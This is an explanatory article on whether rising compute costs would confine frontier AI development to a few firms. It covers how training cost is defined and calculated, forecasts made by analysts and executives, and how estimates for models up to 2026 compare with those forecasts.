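# The expectation that compute costs would limit frontier AI to a few firms, and how it fared

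## What does it cost to train a frontier model?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems available to the public at a given date, such as GPT-4 when the American company OpenAI released it in March 2023. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Between 2022 and 2024, many researchers, executives and policy analysts expected a single training run to cost more than a billion dollars. They thought only a handful of firms backed by large cloud companies could keep paying that much.

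People who worry about an AI catastrophe care how many frontier developers there are, because a few could agree on precautions more easily than dozens racing one another, and governments could watch them more easily. But those few would also control a very powerful technology with little public oversight. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) discusses this trade-off alongside its forecast of rising costs.

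Whether costs rose out of reach depends partly on what "cost" means. Analysts have put GPT-4's cost at $40 million, $78 million and $800 million, and all three figures are defensible.

### How developers build a model

A large language model is a neural network, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. A computer multiplies and adds these numbers to turn text into a prediction of what comes next. The parameters start as random values. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the network text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), has it predict each next token, and adjusts the parameters after each batch to reduce the errors. According to Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens over more than 100 days.

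A pretrained model continues text well but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and a person, another model, or an automatic check scores the attempts. An automatic check might run the code the model wrote, for example. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to work through a problem step by step before it answers. The final training run of a released model includes all these stages, but not the earlier experiments.

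All of this is arithmetic, and "compute" is the field's word for the amount of it. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which Our World in Data describes as a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. (A chip's speed is in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with the total.) A rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to a database of models kept by a research group that tracks AI's inputs, gives the compute of a pretraining run:

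compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

For every token that passes through the network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, bringing the total to about six. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens, each seen once, therefore takes roughly 10²⁶ operations (FLOP). For models that use only part of the network for each token, only the active parameters count.

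Developers buy so much compute because using more of it has tended to produce better models. Researchers at OpenAI in 2020, and at DeepMind in 2022, found that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as its parameters and training data grow, a relationship known as a scaling law. The curve flattens, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the compute, and budgets that follow the curve grow by multiples too. Models can also improve without greater scale. Stanford HAI points to OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful selection of its training data.

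### Four things called "the cost of a model"

The lowest of the usual figures is the amortised cost of the final training run. Chips outlast the run, so this figure counts only the value they lose during training, plus electricity. Cottier and colleagues assumed that chips lose value as fast as newer chips improve, which leaves a chip worth about 72% of its purchase price after a year. On that assumption, a three-month run uses up about 8% of its chips' initial value. They estimated the cost at $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023.

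The cost of the same run can also be estimated at rental prices, by multiplying chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) by the price a cloud company charges. Rent has to cover the owner's profit, and Cottier and colleagues found that this method gives results about twice as high on average. Stanford's AI Index has used it for years. Smart AI Trends (2026), a blog that relays the index's 2025 figures, gives $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra, which reverses the order of the two models. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, at an estimated cost of about $5,000 each, so a public rental price is a poor guide to what Google paid.

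Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, twenty times the amortised cost. They consider the amortised cost a better guide to the economics of training over several years, but use the purchase price to judge how much capital a newcomer must raise. A newcomer that can rent hardware avoids needing most of that capital. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI itself owned little of its computing hardware in 2024 and relied on cloud companies.

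Before a final run, developers also use compute to test ideas at smaller scales, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a single model took between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run, with a median of 2.2. They based this on a few older models and on Meta's account of how it divided its computing. Company-wide budgets suggest a much larger multiple. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which final runs took only a small part. That total is uncertain because it relies on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection, and on Epoch AI's guess that the company spread its research spending over two years in its accounts. Budgets have grown a great deal since. Anthropic, the maker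 of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Comparing these figures with one another causes much confusion. Comments from Anthropic suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model of early 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch AI used those comments to estimate how much compute the training itself used. A newcomer with $50 million would not necessarily have been able to make the model, because it would have needed to know in advance which data and methods to use, and most of the research budget goes to finding that out.

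### The cost equation

For a run at rental prices, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI newsletter, use this equation:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak is the manufacturer's stated maximum speed for the chip. Utilisation is the share of that speed a training run achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

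A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $160 million at $2 per chip-hour. This assumes chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the rating at the usual 16-bit precision for Nvidia's H100 and the H800, a related chip with slower connections. At 35% utilisation, each chip completes about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the run takes about 80 million chip-hours. A cluster of 30,000 chips would finish in a little under four months.

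Neither the utilisation nor the price is a constant, and the answer moves a long way with them:

| Utilisation | Chip-hours | Cost at $1.50 an hour | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56 million | $84 million | $112 million | $169 million |
| 35% | 80 million | $120 million | $160 million | $241 million |
| 15% | 187 million | $281 million | $374 million | $562 million |

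Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30 to 50%. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% for pretraining on the H800 because its memory and connections are slower. They also assume a price of $1.50 to $3, so a careful analyst might arrive at any figure in the table for a run of the same size.

Reinforcement learning lowers utilisation further. The model generates its attempts one token at a time, and for each token the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Denain and Wu put utilisation during reinforcement learning at 5 to 20% in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix, which suggests how little outsiders know about it. At 10%, the same 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $562 million at $2 an hour, three and a half times the cost in the worked example. Two models with equal FLOP counts can therefore differ greatly in cost if one had much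 more reinforcement learning.

By contrast, training with coarser, 8-bit numbers lowers the estimated cost, because chips process them faster. For a model that the Chinese company MiniMax trained this way, Denain and Wu raise the peak speed to 1.513 × 10¹⁵. At that speed, with everything else unchanged, the cost in the worked example falls to about $105 million.

The price of a chip-hour depends on the market. A one-year contract for an H100, a chip that dates from 2022, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys buyers and sellers of computing. By mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 and the median advertised rate at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Advertised prices are a poor guide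 because most large deals are private contracts. The worked example would have cost about $136 million at the October 2025 price and $220 million at the index price a year later, though this comparison is loose because the two series track different kinds of rental. The rise has not been steady, and in late November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden glut.

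The FLOP count is often itself a guess. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their largest models. For these models, analysts work from news reports, satellite images of data centres or benchmark scores. Epoch AI attaches an error margin to each entry in its database, and its entry for GPT-4 is in the least precise category, where the true figure may be about 30 times higher or lower.

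When the cluster is better known than the FLOP count, analysts can estimate cost directly from chip-hours. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI used ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour. The low ends of all three ranges give a cost of $130 million, and the high ends give $1.2 billion. The true cost is probably well inside those limits, but any single figure quoted for a frontier model is a point chosen from a similar range. For Grok 4, Epoch AI estimated 246 million H100-hours and $490 million, which is again about $2 per H100-hour.

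### Where the money went in GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

The most detailed public breakdown, by Cottier and colleagues, only covers models up to 2023. For GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and two older models, they added up the costs of amortised hardware, energy and research staff throughout development, including experiments. Hardware made up 47 to 64% of the total, staff 29 to 49% and energy 2 to 6%. Chips were the largest hardware cost, ahead of other server components and networking.

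The hardware for GPT-4 cost $90 million, compared with $4 million for GPT-3 in 2020. If hardware made up 47 to 64% of the total, GPT-4 cost between $140 million and $190 million to develop. The number of people credited also grew, from 25 for GPT-3 to 284 for GPT-4.

Staff accounted for 49% of Gemini Ultra's cost, the highest share of the four models. Google's cheap TPUs kept hardware costs low, and the model's paper lists 941 contributors. Nobody outside Google knows how much time each of them gave. Cottier and colleagues assumed a median of about 1% of a full-time job for 428 of them, and they warn that even this may be too much. Without equity, staff costs across the four models fall to between 19 and 33% of the total. Electricity was a minor expense, but Gemini Ultra's cluster needed about 35 megawatts, a substantial amount to secure in one place.

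The breakdown leaves out the cost of data-centre buildings and training data. The paper estimates that its amortised figures are accurate to within a factor of three or four for models trained on ordinary graphics chips, and a factor of five for those trained on TPUs. The method could be checked against reported spending for only two models, BLOOM and Meta's OPT-175B, both much smaller than GPT-4. It underestimated both, giving $0.8 million for BLOOM against a reported figure of roughly $1.2 million, and $0.7 million for OPT-175B against about $2 million.

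## Who expected costs to limit the frontier to a few firms, and why?

Analysts and executives both expected training costs to reduce the number of firms at the frontier. The analysts measured how fast costs had been rising and extrapolated the trend. The executives, whose companies trained the models, told investors and interviewers what they planned to spend, and they expected higher costs sooner than the analysts did.

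### Extending the cost trend

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calculated the cost of continuing that trend. They used the prices Google advertised for its TPUs and assumed that every chip ran at full speed, which kept their estimates low. A model on the trend line would have cost about $450 million at the end of 2021. By October 2022 the cost would reach $3.5 billion, the price of the National Ignition Facility, an American fusion laboratory. By June 2026 it would exceed the gross domestic product of the United States. Even if a dollar bought twice as much compute every two years, the cost would still pass GDP in May 2027.

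Lohn and Musser doubted that anyone would spend this much. They concluded that growth in compute had to slow within two or three years, and suspected that it already had, since GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute implied by the trend line for the largest model at its release. They also worried about chip supply and the difficulty of making thousands of chips work on one model without data getting held up between them. But they warned that leaving the best systems to the few research centres with very large budgets "risks creating oligopolistic markets", meaning markets with only a few sellers. This could happen even if costs did not rise forever, since a model a hundred times the size of GPT-3 would, by their estimate, cost about $200 million, far more than a university department could afford.

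Later measurements found slower growth. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre 2024), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, used doubling times of 7 months for compute and 9.7 months for cost. Slower growth made concentration more plausible, because a cost that doubles every nine or ten months can keep rising for most of a decade, with fewer firms able to afford it each year. A cost on course to reach GDP in four years would have to stop rising almost at once.

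Cottier and colleagues made the most careful forecast of this kind. They took 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release, and fitted a line to the amortised cost of their final training runs. Costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Rental prices gave almost the same rate. They then started from $40 million for GPT-4 in March 2023 and extended the line to the beginning of 2027, which is 3.8 years:

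$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion

The first billion-dollar run would come in spring 2026 at one end of the confidence interval and in late 2027 at the other. The starting figure matters about as much. If GPT-4 cost three times the estimate, which is within its margin of error, the date would be about fifteen months earlier.

They wrote that only a handful of large companies and governments could work at the frontier if the trend continued. TIME's *The Billion-Dollar Price Tag of Building AI*, a report on the study, named the organizations likely to remain: Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta; start-ups that such companies had funded, including OpenAI and Anthropic; and the occasional outsider with a wealthy backer, such as the Technology Innovation Institute, which the United Arab Emirates government funds. Even this group seemed to be shrinking. In March 2024 Microsoft had hired most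 of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up in which it was the biggest investor.

Scharre assumed nearly the same growth rate as Cottier and colleagues but projected much higher costs for a final training run, at $280 million in 2024, $3.6 billion in 2027 and $50 billion in 2030. Most of the gap arises because Scharre counts growth from 2022, when OpenAI trained GPT-4, while Cottier and colleagues count it from the model's release in March 2023. At this rate, a little over a year of extra growth nearly triples the result.

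Scharre did not expect the trend to continue indefinitely. He thought the largest corporations could spend tens of billions of dollars a year on training if the payoff justified it. Meta's entire capital spending in 2022 was $32 billion, and the Manhattan Project cost a little over $30 billion in 2022 dollars. If the trend continued, training costs would reach that limit in the late 2020s. He therefore also made a slower projection, in which the doubling time lengthens by a month and a half every year and costs reach $1 billion by 2027, $10 billion by 2033 and $100 billion by 2041. He called the rate of slowing arbitrary and said the projection was not a prediction. Spending could exceed the limit if governments paid for training or if AI earned companies enough to spend more, but neither projection included AI revenue.

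Epoch AI projected an even steeper rise in costs. *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024), a Fortune article, reproduced its median projection of $140 billion for the hardware of a single model in 2030. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, described the projection as "a naive extrapolation based on historical data". Lennart Heim, who had worked with Sevilla on measuring compute, told Fortune that nobody would put 1% of GDP into one training run unless the resulting capabilities were "quite good".

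By January 2025 the expectation had appeared in official advice. The *International AI Safety Report*, written for some thirty governments by about a hundred experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described the high up-front cost of leading models as a barrier to entry. It listed market concentration among the risks of AI because a flaw in one widely used model could disrupt many sectors at once.

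### What the executives expected

In April 2023, TechCrunch obtained an Anthropic investor presentation. According to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, which relays the story, the company wanted to raise as much as $5 billion over two years. It planned to build a model, tentatively called "Claude-Next", ten times more capable than the strongest AI at the time, and said this would require spending a billion dollars over 18 months. Because that sum covers the whole period, it should not be compared with the cost of a single training run.

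In the same presentation, Anthropic told investors that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. Rising costs alone don't support the second claim, because a newcomer who could raise the larger sum needed each year might still catch up. The leaders would be impossible to catch only if their models gave them something that money cannot buy, such as a growing advantage in building the next model.

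Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the most quoted remark in June 2023, during a visit to India. The investor Rajan Anandan asked him about the chances of a small Indian team with a limited budget. According to DailyAI, Altman's reply began, "It's totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models". (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can adapt to their own uses.) He added that it was the founders' job to try anyway. The remark concerned only small teams and included neither a cost nor a date. On another visit to India in February 2025, according to Storyboard18, Altman suggested that people had perhaps taken it out of context, but said that staying at the frontier of pretrained models was still expensive.

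Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, repeatedly gave specific cost forecasts. In August 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, that he expected spending on the largest models to rise by a factor of about 100, though he set no date in that answer. According to Meyer, he predicted in the same month that there would be models costing over $1 billion in 2024 and said that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model". In a conversation with an investor that appeared that September, Amodei and Midha (2023), *Improving AI*, he said that the most expensive models of the day cost about $100 million, give or take a factor of two. He expected several companies to have models costing around $1 billion in 2024, and models costing several billion, perhaps even $10 billion, in 2025.

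Amodei's figures imply that costs grow tenfold each year, whereas they grew by a factor of 2.4 a year in the historical data. On the trend that Cottier and colleagues measured, the largest run at the end of 2025 would have cost less than $500 million. Part of the difference may come from how Amodei defined cost. Cottier and colleagues took him to mean the amortised cost, but his $100 million for 2023 is two and a half times their amortised figure for GPT-4 and closer to the estimate at rental prices. A different definition would raise or lower all his figures together, so it would not explain the faster growth. Cottier told TIME that costs might well rise above the trend for a couple of years and then return to it.

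Amodei's dates later slipped a little. In April 2024, according to The Decoder, he told the journalist Ezra Klein that models then in training, due late that year or early the next, would cost closer to $1 billion. Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway* reported that he later spoke of ten or a hundred billion dollars in "2025, 2026, maybe 2027". That forecast is hard to get wrong because it spans three years and a factor of ten in cost.

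The forecasts differ most over how soon the bills would arrive:

| Forecast | Run costing $1 billion | Run costing $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, August and September 2023 | 2024 | perhaps 2025 |
| Amodei, 2024 | late 2024 or early 2025 | 2025 to 2027 |
| Scharre, trend continues | 2025 or 2026 | 2028 |
| Scharre, growth slows | 2027 | 2033 |
| Cottier and colleagues | start of 2027 | 2029 |

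(Two of the dates are not in the sources but follow from the growth rates there: $1 billion on Scharre's continuing trend, and $10 billion for Cottier and colleagues.)

Executives knew their own companies' plans, which outside analysts could only guess at. They also had reasons to overstate the costs. Anthropic was asking investors for billions of dollars, and OpenAI would benefit if people believed nobody else could compete. But Amodei did not assume that Anthropic would be among the few firms left at the frontier. When Patel asked what Anthropic would do once its giant rivals were running $10 billion training runs, he answered that if staying at the frontier cost too much, Anthropic would not do it. The sums had surprised even people close to the company. Anjney Midha recalled a call from Amodei and a co-founder about three years earlier, when they were starting Anthropic. Midha thought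 they needed $500,000, and Amodei had to explain that he meant $500 million.

### The fixed-cost argument

Many companies can raise a billion dollars if they expect to earn it back, so a high price limits a market to a few firms only if few of them can earn it back. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), a Brookings Institution working paper, gives the fullest answer from this period to how many can.

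They first point out that a developer has to pay for chips, data and staff before it serves any customers, while each answer after that costs little. Altman had put the cost of a ChatGPT conversation at "single-digit cents". A developer with more customers can therefore spread the cost of training across more of them.

Suppose that a model costs $1 billion to develop and that each conversation costs one cent to run. A firm with 100 billion conversations a year recovers the development cost by adding one cent to each. A firm with a tenth of the customers has to add ten cents:

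| Firm | Conversations in a year | Development cost per conversation | Running cost per conversation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm, $1 billion model | 100 billion | 1 cent | 1 cent | 2 cents |
| Small firm, $1 billion model | 10 billion | 10 cents | 1 cent | 11 cents |
| Small firm, $100 million model | 10 billion | 1 cent | 1 cent | 2 cents |

At a price of three cents, the large firm makes a profit of $1 billion. The small firm with an equally good model loses $800 million, and it cannot charge more because its customers would leave. If it builds a cheaper, weaker model instead, it can match the large firm's costs and sell to people who do not need the best model.

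General-purpose models strengthen the effect. The same model can plan a holiday and find errors in computer code, so a developer can spread one training bill over customers in many industries. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more could. Vipra and Korinek thought the market for the most capable models tended toward natural monopoly. A second firm would have to pay for training again to produce a similar model.

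Revenue then helps to pay for the next model. In the example, the large firm takes in $3 billion, spends $1 billion on running the model and has $2 billion left, enough to cover its current model and another at the same price. The small firm with the expensive model has $200 million left, a fifth of what its current model cost. Vipra and Korinek say little about this step, but they note that OpenAI, once mainly a research organisation, began selling products to pay for its computing. The step matters a good deal for the forecasts because a firm that can pay for each model with revenue from the last does not reach the spending ceiling that Scharre described.

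Money was also not enough to get hold of everything a newcomer needed. Vipra and Korinek list several scarce inputs:

- Demand for chips and cloud servers exceeded supply, and established developers had contracts that saw them through shortages.
- Engineers able to build frontier models took years to train. A newcomer would have to hire some of them from the leaders, and would probably have to pay them extra to join a company that was behind.
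- The large technology companies controlled most of the data that people generate online, including emails, documents and videos.
- Developers had begun to keep their methods secret. OpenAI withheld the size and design of GPT-4, citing both competition and safety.

Amodei told Patel that Anthropic had found design improvements that gave the same result as more compute, and that it shared each one only with the employees who needed to know.

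The scarcity of chips also led people to expect that the few remaining firms would depend on hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres. Microsoft had reportedly spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer for OpenAI, and its investment in OpenAI made it the company's exclusive cloud provider. Google had invested in Anthropic and was its preferred cloud provider. According to Scharre, by early 2024 Microsoft had put $10 billion into OpenAI, while Amazon had put $4 billion and Google $2 billion into Anthropic. Vipra and Korinek observed that every private developer of the most advanced models had links to an existing technology giant.

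They expected a few leaders with intense competition just behind them, a more moderate conclusion than the phrase "natural monopoly" suggests. Models a step behind the frontier can run on older chips, which are cheaper and easier to find, and many more engineers know how to build such models. They thought the computing costs of 2023 were high but "not high enough to deter entry for long" at the performance models had then reached. They expected the serious barrier to come with larger models.

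The reasoning behind the fixed-cost argument is sound, but it assumes that running costs are small, and Vipra and Korinek admit that these are harder to analyse. If each conversation in the example cost ten cents to run instead of one, the large firm's total would be 11 cents and the small firm's 20. The small firm's costs would then be less than twice its rival's instead of more than five times. The argument also assumes that enough customers will insist on the best model. Philipp Schmid of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, disputed this in Meyer's article. He argued that a small model tuned for one job, such as turning plain requests into database queries, could beat GPT-4 at that job with a tiny fraction of its parameters. He expected a few big closed models to exist alongside many small ones.

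### Forecasts that pointed the other way

In May 2023 SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a senior Google engineer under the title "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". The engineer argued that neither company had a moat, business slang for whatever stops competitors from taking a company's customers. Meta had recently released a language model called LLaMA to researchers, and within weeks outsiders were adapting it cheaply and sharing the results. The engineer thought these volunteers could add features that Google's own teams could not, and that Google should try to lead the open-source community instead of competing with it.

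Much of the memo's evidence came from models like Alpaca, which researchers at Stanford made by training a small version of LLaMA on answers from ChatGPT. If a cheap copy could come close to the original, whoever paid for the original would struggle to earn the money back. Vipra and Korinek responded by citing a study from later in 2023, in which Gudibande and colleagues tested such imitations. The copies did well on general questions but lacked the breadth and depth of the models they imitated. This finding undermined the memo's best example but left open whether outsiders might catch up by a better method. Vipra and Korinek also accepted one of the memo's points, that secrets may protect a company less than control of the products and services around its model.

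Scharre, whose cost projections were among the highest, expected an "oligopoly at the frontier" and rapid proliferation behind it. He estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance every 8.4 months, and that the compute a dollar could buy doubled every 2.1 years. Over five years, the algorithms would cut the cost of matching a model's performance about 140-fold and the chips about fivefold. The combined reduction is roughly 700-fold, which he rounded to 1,000. By his figure, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $100,000 five years later.

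This held even for developers who could not buy the best chips. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and Scharre estimated that by 2027 a developer limited to older chips could pay about ten times as much for the same training. Yet it would trail the leaders by only two to three years in reaching a given level, because better algorithms would help it too. He said this would happen only if researchers kept sharing their improvements, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already begun to hold back details.

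Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has argued since the 2000s that advanced AI could kill everyone, had reached a similar view from a different starting point. In "AGI Ruin", an essay of June 2022, he wrote that two years after the leading actor became able to destroy the world with AI, five other actors would be able to as well, because suitable chips were everywhere and researchers kept improving algorithms and publishing them. He argued that if all the leading developers agreed to hold back, they would only gain time, since weaker actors would eventually be able to do the same with a smaller share of the world's computing power. He gave no calculation for the two numbers, so they are best read as rough guesses.

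Much of the apparent disagreement comes from people counting different things. Yudkowsky counted the actors who reach a fixed level of capability some time after the first. Cottier and colleagues counted those who can pay for the largest current run, which gets bigger every year. They could both be right, because costs at the frontier can rise while the cost of reaching any given level falls. Six actors after two years is also still a small number. The Google engineer and Anthropic did disagree. The engineer thought the gap between leaders and followers was closing, while Anthropic's presentation told investors that it would become too wide to close.

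### Four claims to check

The expectation that costs would limit the frontier to a few firms combines four claims, and some could turn out true while others fail.

1. *Frontier training runs come to cost a billion dollars or more.* Cottier and colleagues gave the start of 2027 as the date and meant the amortised cost of a final run. Amodei said 2024 without defining his terms. Yearly computing budgets and chip purchases of that size do not count.

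2. *Only a few organisations can pay for such runs.* This depends on revenue and on the mood of investors as well as on the price. A billion dollars is prohibitive for a company with no customers and affordable for one that earns ten billion a year. The evidence to look for is the number of developers who actually reach the frontier.

3. *Those few depend on hyperscalers.* TIME's list of survivors consisted mostly of technology giants and the companies they backed. A developer could escape this dependence by raising money elsewhere or building its own data centres, and the frontier might still have only a few firms on it.

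4. *The leaders pull away from everyone else.* Anthropic's presentation made this claim outright. Vipra and Korinek came near it when they wrote that models able to improve themselves could give lasting advantages to the incumbents that invested most. If the claim is right, followers should take longer and longer to match what the leaders have done. Scharre expected even developers with restricted access to chips to need only two to three years.

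## Did training runs become as expensive as predicted?

The most expensive training run with a public cost estimate is Grok 4's. Elon Musk's xAI released the model in July 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that training it cost $490 million, about half of the billion dollars that many people expected. Some later run may well have cost more, but outsiders can't tell because the leading developers keep the necessary figures secret. Much more is known about these companies' total spending, which is now tens of billions of dollars a year.

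### The largest known runs

The table compares large runs since GPT-4 with the trend that Cottier and colleagues measured. The last column shows what each model would have cost at its release if costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year from their figure of $40 million for GPT-4. Epoch AI made most of the estimates, including the judgement about GPT-5, which is from *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The only first-hand figure for 2026 is from Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates model sizes on the forum LessWrong, guessed the figure for Claude Fable 5 in a reply there to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. An asterisk marks a cost calculated from the FLOP figure at $160 million per 10²⁶ FLOP, the rate in the worked example above.

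| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Estimated cost | Who made the estimate | Trend at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million amortised, $78 million at rental prices | Epoch AI (FLOP), Cottier and colleagues, Stanford HAI | $40 million |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | $30 million amortised, $191 million at rental prices | Epoch AI (FLOP), Cottier and colleagues, Stanford HAI | $76 million |
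| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $61 million* | Epoch AI | $110 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $61 million* | Epoch AI | $130 million |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | – | Epoch AI | $220 million |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | $130 million to $1.2 billion, probably a little less than Grok 4 | Epoch AI | $220 million |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ | $80 million to $320 million* | Epoch AI | $270 million |
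| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | $490 million | Epoch AI | $300 million |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | less than GPT-4.5 | – | Epoch AI | $330 million |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | under 10²⁶ | under $160 million* | Kaplan | $460 million to $1.1 billion |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | perhaps 3 × 10²⁶ | $480 million* | Nesov | $680 million |

The costs with an asterisk are rough. The same calculation would give $800 million for Grok 4, far above Epoch AI's estimate, which comes from counting chip-hours. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 246 million chip-hours, imply that the chips ran at 57% of their peak speed, compared with the usual 30 to 50%. Either xAI trained unusually efficiently, perhaps by using 8-bit numbers for part of the run, or one of the figures is wrong. Both figures depend on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI describes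 as often vague. Grok 3 has no cost in the table for the same reason.

Even so, the trend held up well until mid-2025. The two models from 2024 probably cost about half of what the trend implied, and Grok 4 cost about 60% more. Epoch AI calculated Grok 4's cost as $490 million both from rental prices and from chip depreciation plus electricity, so the figure is comparable with the amortised costs in the trend. Scharre's forecast was somewhat too high, since his figure of $280 million for 2024 and his growth rate imply about $660 million for 2025.

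The executives' forecasts were much further off. Amodei predicted in 2023 that models would cost around $1 billion in 2024 and perhaps $10 billion in 2025. Late in 2024 he told an interviewer that runs already cost about $1 billion and would cost a few billion in 2025, the Marketing AI Institute reported. No model released in either year has a central cost estimate near those sums. Anthropic's own models were among the cheap ones. The company said Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but added that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025).

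GPT-4.5 was the training run of that period most likely to have cost a billion dollars, but estimates of its cost differ widely. The range in the table reaches $1.2 billion, while Epoch AI expects it cost slightly less than Grok 4. Epoch AI's database lists only 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for it, which would cost about $100 million. That FLOP figure is probably too low because of how Epoch AI estimated it. When a developer publishes no details, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from how much other models needed to reach similar benchmark scores. In a test on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method underestimates compute for models that used a great deal of it but scored only moderately well, and overestimates it for very efficient models.

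### The best models stopped being the largest

OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Earlier generations of GPT had each used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, pretraining alone would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. That would have cost about $1.6 billion at the rate in the worked example.

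Epoch AI attributes this to a change in where extra compute was most useful. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on all later stages. Then they found ways to use much more reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. Because this stage had used so little compute, tripling it cost little, and it improved the model at least as much as tripling the compute for pretraining. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods could give the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute.

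OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same treatment. But a bigger model takes longer to produce each attempt at a task, and the developer has to repeat many experiments at the larger size. OpenAI was short of time because Anthropic's models kept beating its own at coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models, which was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective.

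Benchmark results show the same reversal. Kaplan's article includes scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from the same year, scored 149. GPT-4.5's larger pretraining run had made it clearly better than o3 at predicting text, but o3 overtook it through reinforcement learning.

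Cottier and colleagues measured the models that used the most compute and assumed that these would be the frontier. That assumption weakens the forecasts, whether or not their arithmetic was right. The compute of the largest runs did keep growing about fivefold a year. But according to Epoch AI, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, or less than about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That much compute would cost about $100 million at the rate in the worked example. A developer could therefore fall far behind in the size of its runs and still have one of the best models.

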